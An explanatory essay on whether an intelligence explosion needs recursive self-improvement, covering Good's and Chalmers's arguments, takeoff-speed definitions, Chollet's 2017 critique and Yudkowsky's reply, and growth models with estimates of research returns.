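# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Recursive Self-Improvement? Self-Improvement Loops, One-Off Jumps and the Limits of Intelligence

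## What an intelligence explosion is, and how it differs from a fast takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by a feedback loop in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. It has since become the best-known reason for expecting superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans in essentially all cognitive domains) to arrive suddenly. An explosion is one process that could produce this outcome, but other mechanisms might also produce it, so the explosion and the sudden arrival are distinct, even though people often speak of them as the same event.

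The difference matters for policy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, and he lists legal limits on this practice among the possible responses. Such limits would help if the danger comes from repeated self-improvement, but they would do much less if a single new design made by people could produce an equally large gain in intelligence.

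### Good's argument

An early version dates from 1959, when Good, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
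2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. Many quotations omit this proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it.

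Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is ambiguous, because "better" could mean better than the machines humans design or better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from the first meaning to the second. The machine designs better than humans do, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. This still assumes that a more intelligent machine is possible.

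Step 3 ends with one better machine, but step 4 requires a series of them, and Good gives no argument for the series in his famous passage. Ord calls the iteration "implicit" there. Good comes closer in his abstract, where he writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", but those designers could keep producing successors that are barely better than themselves.

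Chalmers supplies the missing step as a proof by induction. The first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount. If that machine and each successor in turn create a machine more intelligent than themselves by at least the same amount, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This condition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

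Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation after the start is more than a hundred times as intelligent, and a hundredfold is the multiple Chalmers offers as a possible mark of superintelligence. The series does not have to be endless, only long enough. But Chalmers also describes a way for the thesis to fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines keep improving forever and never get more than about 21% above where they began. (Both calculations need a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers concedes that rescaling the measure, for instance logarithmically, can make the argument fail.)

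None of Good's steps includes a timescale. Chalmers reaches "soon after" by adding a separate premise, that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than our own. Even then, he takes "soon" to mean within decades.

### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. In an essay on takeoff speed, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call it fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A system that matches a competent researcher in January and outperforms every human institution by June has gone through a fast takeoff, whatever caused the improvement.

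Other writers define takeoff speeds differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, according to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014). The January-to-June case is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the growth of the world economy, in a definition quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than any economic growth in history.

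A takeoff's speed is also distinct from its continuity. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is. Progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, however steep. AI could improve along a smooth, accelerating curve and take off in weeks without any jumps.

### The loop: narrow and wide definitions

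Recursive self-improvement, or "the loop" for short, is a feedback process in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developers use the savings to train a stronger model, which finds the next saving sooner than the old one would have.

In the older, narrower definition of self-improvement, a program rewrites itself, and people have no part in the work once it has started. In a mailing-list post of November 1999, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A seed AI might inspect the routine it uses to search for solutions, write a faster one, install it, and use it to look for its next change.

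Ord uses the term "very inclusively". His definition covers research in which humans still do almost all of the work as well as research in which AI does everything. It covers an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. A loop counts whether it explodes, speeds up progress by some fixed multiple, or fizzles out. Ord's minor existing examples include the use of AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, even though no program rewrote itself in that case.

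Two people can therefore agree on every fact about present-day AI research and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. According to Barnett, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, places self-improvement on a continuum instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. At one end, the entire world works to improve a system, and at the other, a lone system improves only itself.

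The wide definition includes some very weak loops. Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but its effect is too small to notice. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mostly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. An AI company could run a loop in Ord's sense for years before reaching crossover.

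### One-off jumps, headroom and overhang

A one-off jump is a large gain in capability from a single new design or training run, without repeated self-improvement. For example, a small team might have an unfamiliar kind of learning algorithm that is interesting but not useful in the spring. After correcting one basic mistake and training the system again, the team could have a system by summer that outperforms the best human scientists. The system learned a great deal during that run, but this was not a self-improvement loop, because people wrote the training procedure and it stayed the same throughout.

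Grace measures such jumps by extrapolating the earlier trend and asking how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain, a method Barnett also reports. A jump worth fifty years would be unusual, whereas one worth two years is an ordinary good result in a busy field.

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that if one key insight long eludes programmers, the AI that finally incorporates it might leap from below human level to radically above it. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes this passage and calls it "grossly implausible" that a single insight could be all that is missing. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, goes much further than Bostrom in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and expects a sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

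How far a jump or a loop can go depends on headroom, the distance between a system's capability and the best that is possible. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has no headroom, since no opponent can do better than draw against it. For general intelligence, headroom depends on what one holds fixed. Ord points out that even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence achievable with the same computing power, so a system could have no room left to improve as a neural network but plenty if it could switch to a different design. If the first general AI of a new kind arrives with little headroom of any sort, self-improvement would add little, even if the takeoff had been very fast.

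An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, data or ideas that a new system can exploit at once. CeSIA describes two common types. A hardware overhang exists when the world has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems but lacks the software, so the first such system could soon be followed by a great many copies. A data overhang exists when there is plenty to learn from but no algorithm can use it well. Bostrom's example is an AI that reads the whole internet soon after reaching human level. A participant in Grace's reading group asked why a slightly less able predecessor would not have read it already. The same question applies to any supposed overhang, because something must have kept earlier systems from using up the stock.

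### Which part of the dispute is verbal

In a reply to critics, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". An explosion in this sense requires recursive self-improvement by definition, so no discovery about AI could show otherwise.

The definition of a fast takeoff specifies only two levels of capability and the time between them, and contains no such clause. Confusion arises because many writers have used words for the outcome and words for the mechanism interchangeably. "Foom", slang for a very sudden takeoff, is an example. Yudkowsky originally proposed recursive self-improvement as the cause of foom, but later suggested, according to Barnett, that it was not necessary. Byrnes says outright that foom does not require it. His claim is consistent if "foom" just means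 a sudden rise in capability, but readers who take the word to mean a self-improvement loop will find it contradictory.

The same ambiguity affects the critics. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that artificial agents' general intelligence will grow through recursive self-improvement, at a sustained and accelerating rate, until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improvement loops do not explode. Even if both are right, a fast takeoff could still happen through a one-off jump.

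A loop doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes five years to design, build and test, the hundredfold gain from Chalmers's example takes 245 years. A takeoff can also be fast without each generation of AI speeding up research more than the last. If AI assistance makes research ten times as fast and never any faster, a transition that would have taken human researchers five years takes six months, which is a fast takeoff by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's standard.

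### What remains in dispute

Three questions are left that no choice of words can settle.

One question is whether the self-improvement loop accelerates. Better AI may speed up AI research, but the remaining improvements may also get harder to find, and each cycle takes time. Growth equations can show which of these effects dominates under given assumptions, but whether those assumptions hold has to be measured.

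Another question is whether a single step can be large. Most technologies improve through many modest changes, so someone who expects a one-off jump has to explain why one design would be far more capable than everything before it. Ruling out such a jump requires explaining what would limit the new design once it starts to work.

Good's argument and the one-off jump both assume that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. If the limit is only slightly above that level, a self-improvement loop soon runs out of improvements to make, and a large one-off jump is impossible. Even if the limit is much higher, reaching it could take centuries.

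## Chollet's 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion, and the replies

Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argued that AI will help people build better AI, as earlier tools have done, and that progress will continue at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.)

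Chollet argues against an explosion that begins with a seed AI whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds that of humans. Yudkowsky accepts this as more or less what he originally meant by "seed AI". But by 2017 he preferred to ask how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further optimisation, and he treated recursive self-improvement as only one part of that question. In his reply, he tests only whether Chollet's arguments are valid. Refuting all of them would not show that an explosion will happen, because an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion.

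### Intelligence as fitted to a situation

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a method of solving problems makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. A Go program's intelligence is fitted to the game of Go, an octopus's to the life of an octopus, and a human's to the life of a human. If so, engineers cannot keep making a mind more intelligent just by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can keep raising its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. The body and the environment would have to develop along with the brain.

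Chollet supports this view with the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. In its simplest form, the theorem is that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

To see why, suppose forecasters see the first two results of three coin tosses and predict the third. One always predicts that the second result will repeat, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, because every sequence has a partner that differs only in the third result, such as heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails. For the same reason, no other rule can be right for more than four.

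This result gives every sequence equal weight, which is a strange assumption about the real world. In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem "trivial". It means only that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and he considers it a bad sign that Chollet cites it to establish limits on AI.

Pointing out that the world is not random doesn't fully dispose of the theorem, though. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that the results do not only concern equal weights. Loosely speaking, there are as many ways of weighting the possibilities that favour one method as there are ways that favour its rival. Suppose that repeats are more likely in the coin example, so that the forecaster who predicts them is right 70% of the time. If the two sequences in each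 pair swap weights, that forecaster is right only 30% of the time and the rival is right 70% of the time. Mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer either weighting. A news brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, connects the theorems to the philosopher David Hume, who observed in the 18th century that inferring the future from the past can never be fully reliable. Every learner has to assume something about the world that it cannot prove. (Wolpert adds that there are also many "free lunch" theorems.)

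Yudkowsky replies by showing how far a very weak assumption can go. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. Suppose that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that, before the first toss, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

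The extra numbers have the same effect as counting one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before the first real toss. Before any tosses, the formula gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 0.67, very close to the share of heads so far.

A forecaster who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely learns nothing from past flips. After a thousand heads in a row, that forecaster still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, while Laplace's rule gives 1001/1002.

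Yudkowsky then compares methods by the range of environments in which they work. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias, but anyone who uses it to bet on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time will keep choosing heads and lose 93% of the bets. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred tosses to catch up with the fixed rule on the first coin, but it can learn the second coin's bias just as well. If the results keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and soon predicts each toss with near certainty. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method, has the widest range. It considers every computer program that could have produced the results and gives more weight to shorter programs. It could learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but the calculation is intractable.

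On this account, one mind is more general than another if it copes with a wider range of real-world environments. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, even though evolution prepared neither for it. Human intelligence still has limits, and it would fail in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future. Generality also sacrifices little accuracy. If the coin turns out to be fair, Laplace's rule soon gives probabilities close to 50%, so it predicts almost as well as a rule that assumed a fair coin from the start.

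Chollet also imagines a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes in a moving head.

Yudkowsky treats this as an open empirical question. The motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might be as rigid as the fixed 73% rule. Or it might be like a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule but starts as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. That forecaster's first estimate is also 0.73, but after a thousand tosses of the 7% coin it has fallen to about 0.13 and is still falling, so a strong prior expectation delays learning without preventing it. People can also use the rest of their intelligence, and Yudkowsky expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console,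 just as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

Chollet is right that every learner relies on assumptions and needs some experience of each new task. But this means AI will improve slowly only if it needs a great deal of experience, which the theorem doesn't show. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body, a delay he suggests wouldn't matter.

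Specialisation is also a weaker obstacle to the self-improvement loop than Chollet suggests, because designing AI is a specific problem. A system that was very bad at controlling an octopus's body, and at most other tasks, could still drive the loop if it were very good at AI research.

### The environment as the bottleneck

Chollet argues that if the brain were the main factor in solving problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable and take over the world. In practice, most of them lead ordinary lives. He concludes that circumstances limit what people achieve more than their brains do. In his view, an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably develop no greater abilities than a smart human.

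He also says that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not acquire language or other human behaviour, even after they return to society. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, he adds, would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. In a later interview clip, the AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that Einstein became Einstein because he was a genius who encountered a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he would have remained a patent clerk, and Chollet thinks many people of similar ability are in that position now.

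Aaronson answers the claim about high IQs by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. None of them took over the world, but they show that exceptional minds sometimes achieve exceptional things.

Yudkowsky objects more generally that differences between humans are too small to tell us much about minds outside the human range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it could not have had complex mental machinery that theirs lacked. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, and people differ mostly in the details. Generalising from the most capable existing minds would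 also have led an observer of the cleverest chimpanzees to rule out rockets, and an observer of the best human Go players to rule out AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game in three days.

His point can also be put in terms of evidence, which supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Von Neumann's career would probably have looked much the same whether a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of his, thinking a million times faster, could transform the world or achieve very little. The careers of human geniuses therefore do little to settle what a much larger or faster mind could do.

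The feral children are weak evidence for a similar reason. Human children almost always grow up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop properly without them. Yudkowsky compares this with sight. The visual cortex needs visual input in childhood, but this doesn't mean that all the information needed for seeing comes from outside. Human intelligence likewise depends on growing up among people, but that doesn't show how much of it the surroundings supply.

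Boaz Barak, a computer scientist more sympathetic to the essay, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. His example is William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who had little success as an adult. Barak expects that some program will soon reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but he does not consider this the important threshold. He notes, however, that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. This possibility avoids Chollet's comparison because it requires no individual genius.

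Chollet makes a stronger claim about AI research itself, writing that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in it. In reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, in a virtual world where they can use computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. If the computers became a thousand times faster instead, and the researchers stayed the same, he guesses that progress would be at most five times as fast.

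These figures are guesses, but they show where the two men differ. Yudkowsky allows a bottleneck to absorb 95% of the increase in thinking speed, but the fiftyfold acceleration left over would still compress ten years of research into about ten weeks. For Chollet to be right, the remaining benefit would have to be close to zero, and the ordinary lives of clever people do not show that it is.

Chollet's account of Einstein is plausible for human careers. It applies less well to an AI assigned to AI research, because that system already has a big problem to solve. It would still need chips, data and money, and a shortage of these is more likely to limit it than the lack of a suitable problem.

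### Civilisation as the designer

Chollet believes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argues that no individual could build an AI from nothing, but that civilisation will build superhuman AI through the work of countless people over a very long time. He asks whether those AIs will be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and answers "no more than any of us can". He expects them to contribute to civilisation, which will use them to keep improving AI.

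Yudkowsky argues that this conclusion follows only if, roughly, no agent working alone can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has already got through great effort. Chess is a counterexample, because people had studied the game for centuries when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Chollet therefore needs to explain why designing AI differs from playing chess.

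One possible reason, which does not appear in the passages Yudkowsky quotes, is that a chess program can check whether it has won with almost no computation, while someone with an idea for a better AI may need an expensive training run to test it. The cost of experiments could slow the loop down, but it would affect a civilisation as much as a single agent.

Yudkowsky's other example is Kasparov versus the World, a chess game played over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played against Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, because people can exchange ideas only through language, which is slow. He concludes that an AI might match a whole research community with much less computing power.

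The game is good evidence that numbers cannot simply replace ability, but weaker evidence about what an individual can do without a civilisation, because Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players. He later wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game, so the crowd was a far stronger opponent than its typical member. Voting on a single move is also a poor use of 50,000 people. AI research divides into many separate tasks, and large groups are much better at such work.

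An AI could inherit a civilisation's knowledge as well. When Chollet compares a superhuman AI to a smart human, Yudkowsky asks, "It can't eat the Internet?" He also thinks it matters little whether the AI is one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole behaves as if it were pursuing goals coherently. If developers can run thousands of copies of a capable system, the copies could divide the work as human researchers do. Even if Chollet is right that only a civilisation can design better AI, the members of that civilisation would not have to be human.

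In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the technology entrepreneur Florent Crivello admires Chollet's picture of civilisation as an "exocortex", an extension of the brain outside the body. He disputes some of Chollet's other points and thinks the rest still leave room for an intelligence explosion.

Chollet's emphasis on civilisation does expose a weak point in Good's argument. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual humans, but no individual designs a modern AI system. A machine could be better than every researcher in a field without being better than the field as a whole. If only one such machine existed, it might do excellent work and still make little difference to the speed of research. The argument for a rapid explosion therefore needs a further premise, that the machine can do more than the whole field, either because its advantage is enormous or because there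 are enough copies of it.

### Steady progress in self-improving systems

Chollet's remaining argument doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. He observes that self-improving systems are common and that they do not explode. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots. A larger empire has more military power with which to expand, and a richer investor has more money to invest. In each case, he argues, bottlenecks appear elsewhere in the system, or opposing forces arise, and growth ends up roughly linear or levels off. He denies that any complex real-world system follows the formula for exponential growth,

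X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, where a is greater than 1.

In words, the quantity X grows by the same percentage in every period.

Yudkowsky considers this claim "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output about every 23 years. This growth can continue only if every necessary input keeps up or people find a way around the shortage, and so far the world economy has kept growing. One of Chollet's own examples, money that earns 5% compound interest, also counts against the claim, because it follows his formula exactly and doubles about every 14 years. An investor may eventually run out of good investments, but the growth until then is still exponential.

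However, world output also grows when there are more workers and machines, so it doesn't measure scientific progress. The GDP figures refute Chollet's general statement about complex systems but don't settle his narrower claim about science, which he considers the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI.

He develops that claim in another interview clip, the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. Science improves itself, since it produced computers and the internet, which help scientists. But Chollet says that science consumes exponentially growing resources and produces only linear progress. People who believe that progress is exponential tend to count papers or patents, which he regards as measures of how many people work in science. He prefers a method he attributes to the researcher Michael Nielsen, in which experts rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years.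 If progress were exponential, the total significance of the discoveries in each period would rise steeply, but Chollet says it has stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine.

A flat graph here means steady progress, not stagnation. If each decade brings discoveries worth ten points, the total rises from 10 to 20 to 30. The result depends on the scale, though. Experts who rate a discovery against the knowledge of its day may give similar scores to two advances whose practical effects differ enormously. The rescaling problem that Chalmers concedes for intelligence also applies to scientific significance.

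Chollet's explanation is that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". The first people in a new field find the easy ideas, and their successors work harder for smaller discoveries. New researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Larger research communities spend more time communicating, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. He compares science to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would still limit its speed, and if someone removed the air, something else would limit it.

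Yudkowsky's largest concession in his reply is to Chollet's claim that physics, mathematics and medicine have recently advanced at a steady rate, of which he writes "I broadly agree with respect to recent history". He blames human bureaucracies for this steady rate and does not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He also allows that people may be running out of discoveries to make in physics. He gives no evidence that bureaucracies are the cause, and says only that the subject would need a much longer discussion.

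Unlike Chollet, Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use their results to make further progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Crivello also thinks progress has already become exponential. Neither Barak nor Crivello answers Chollet's point about inputs, because Barak's examples and Crivello's claim are both compatible with each advance needing more resources than the last.

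Some of the friction Chollet describes is specific to humans. Every new scientist spends decades learning what others already know, whereas developers can copy a trained AI in full. Human researchers also exchange ideas slowly, while computer systems can exchange large amounts of data quickly. Other kinds of friction would affect AI too. Easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them, and an expensive experiment is still expensive when an AI designs it. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measures how much of the slowdown in science each kind causes.

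Chollet also suggests that scientists' resources adjust to keep progress linear, because the scientific community expects linear progress. If investment falls and discoveries slow, easier problems accumulate and somebody steps in to solve them. The steady pace would then depend partly on how much effort people choose to invest, and developers who wanted the fastest possible progress in AI might choose to invest more.

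Linear progress can also be very fast. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces the same amount of progress and that effort doubles every twenty years, so progress is steady. If AI systems did the research and their combined effort doubled every six months, progress would still be steady, but forty times faster. This assumes that effort keeps its value as it grows, and Chollet would expect new bottlenecks to reduce that value. Even so, his evidence that progress is linear doesn't show how fast linear progress could become.

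Yudkowsky makes a related point with what he calls the "harmless supernova fallacy". One form of it is "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova has a finite temperature, but a flame-resistant suit will not protect anyone who stands next to it. Physical limits will likewise eventually stop any intelligence from growing, but they may lie far beyond the point at which humans can keep up. Another form is "precedented, therefore harmless". A nuclear weapon and an investment account both work through positive feedback loops, but their speeds differ so much that experience with one is no guide to the other. Chollet's list of familiar loops shows that feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. To show that a particular loop will stay slow, he would need to know how fast it runs and how soon bottlenecks will slow it.

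### What Chollet accepts

Chollet's title claims more than his arguments can support, and even fairly sympathetic readers thought so. Barak agrees with parts of the essay but rejects the title. Aaronson finds "some valuable critiques" in the essay, but nothing close to a demonstration that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and he notes that computer science has a demanding standard for showing impossibility. He considers Chollet's certainty "wholly unwarranted", and says the same of the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a technological singularity.

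In the AI Podcast interview Chollet takes a more modest position. He agrees that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that recursively self-improving systems typically do not explode. He expects science to be a good model of what a self-improving AI would do. He calls this an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof of anything", and says he aims to question a dominant narrative. This position is easier to defend than the essay's title, because evidence about bottlenecks can make an explosion less likely without making it impossible.

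In 2025 Chollet also shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can handle unfamiliar problems as well as people can) from about ten years to about five. A talk he gave that year helps explain why. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he identified 2024 as the turning point, when researchers moved towards "test-time adaptation", methods that let a model change its own state while it works on a new problem. Chollet had introduced a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Years of building much larger models had raised scores on it only to about 10%, while people scored above 95%. With test-time adaptation, a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model reached human level.

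An earlier date for AGI is consistent with Chollet's argument against an explosion, since AI could reach human level soon and then improve steadily. But his account of intelligence has moved closer to Yudkowsky's. The 2017 essay ties intelligence to a specific problem. In the 2025 talk, Chollet described intelligence as the ability to deal with new tasks, as distinct from skill at familiar ones. That is close to the kind of generality Yudkowsky illustrates with his coin-tossing examples.

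Chollet's research lab, Ndea, is trying to build a system that writes a small program for each new problem and stores the useful parts in a library. According to The Decoder, each solved problem can add to the library and make later problems easier. Chollet hopes the system will accelerate science. If it also helped to improve AI, this would be recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. Chollet still expects such gains to shrink eventually. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

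## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Chollet and his critics agree that better AI helps research and that progress meets growing resistance. They disagree about which effect is stronger. Economists and AI researchers compare the two with a growth equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is AI capability on some numerical scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r is 0, better AI doesn't change the speed of progress, and A grows along a straight line. If r is 1, the speed is proportional to A, and growth is exponential.

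Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, because A has to increase by twice as much and grows 2^r times as fast. The doublings therefore get longer when r is below 1 and shorter when r is above 1. The table below assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 20 years |
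| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7 months | just under 6 years |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 2 years |

A loop with r = 0.8 is a real self-improvement loop, since better AI speeds up research throughout. It still fades, meaning its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At first, it would be hard to distinguish from an accelerating loop, because the second doubling takes about 14 months at r = 0.8 and about 10 months at r = 1.2.

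If r is above 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time. At r = 1.2 they take about 7.7 years, and A exceeds every finite number before then. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one. The equation can still describe a long stretch of growth before some limit slows it.

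### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The value of r depends on how research works. Most recent estimates start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ / A^β. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless more researchers join.

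When people do all the research, L does not depend on A, and growth slows down unless the workforce keeps expanding. When AI does the research, progress expands the workforce. Suppose that A measures efficiency, meaning the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and that developers devote computing power C to research. Then L = C·A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

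dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the part in brackets is constant, and the equation reduces to the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The loop accelerates exactly when λ is greater than β, because each doubling of A has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.7, then r is 1.2 when β is 0.5, and 0.8 when β is 0.9.

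This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on increasing its intelligence. But the derivation assumes that AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if we simply count researchers, enough weak ones can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If an AI can't do some research tasks at all, adding more copies of it won't get them done.

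### Current estimates for AI software

Many economists use the letter r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β. The ratio and the exponent are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but they usually have different values. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

Researchers estimate the ratio λ/β because they can calculate it from historical growth rates. If A has grown at a steady percentage rate, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. In a field where efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, the ratio is 2.

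Tadepalli compares a new estimate with several earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff, and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both computer vision and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
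| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

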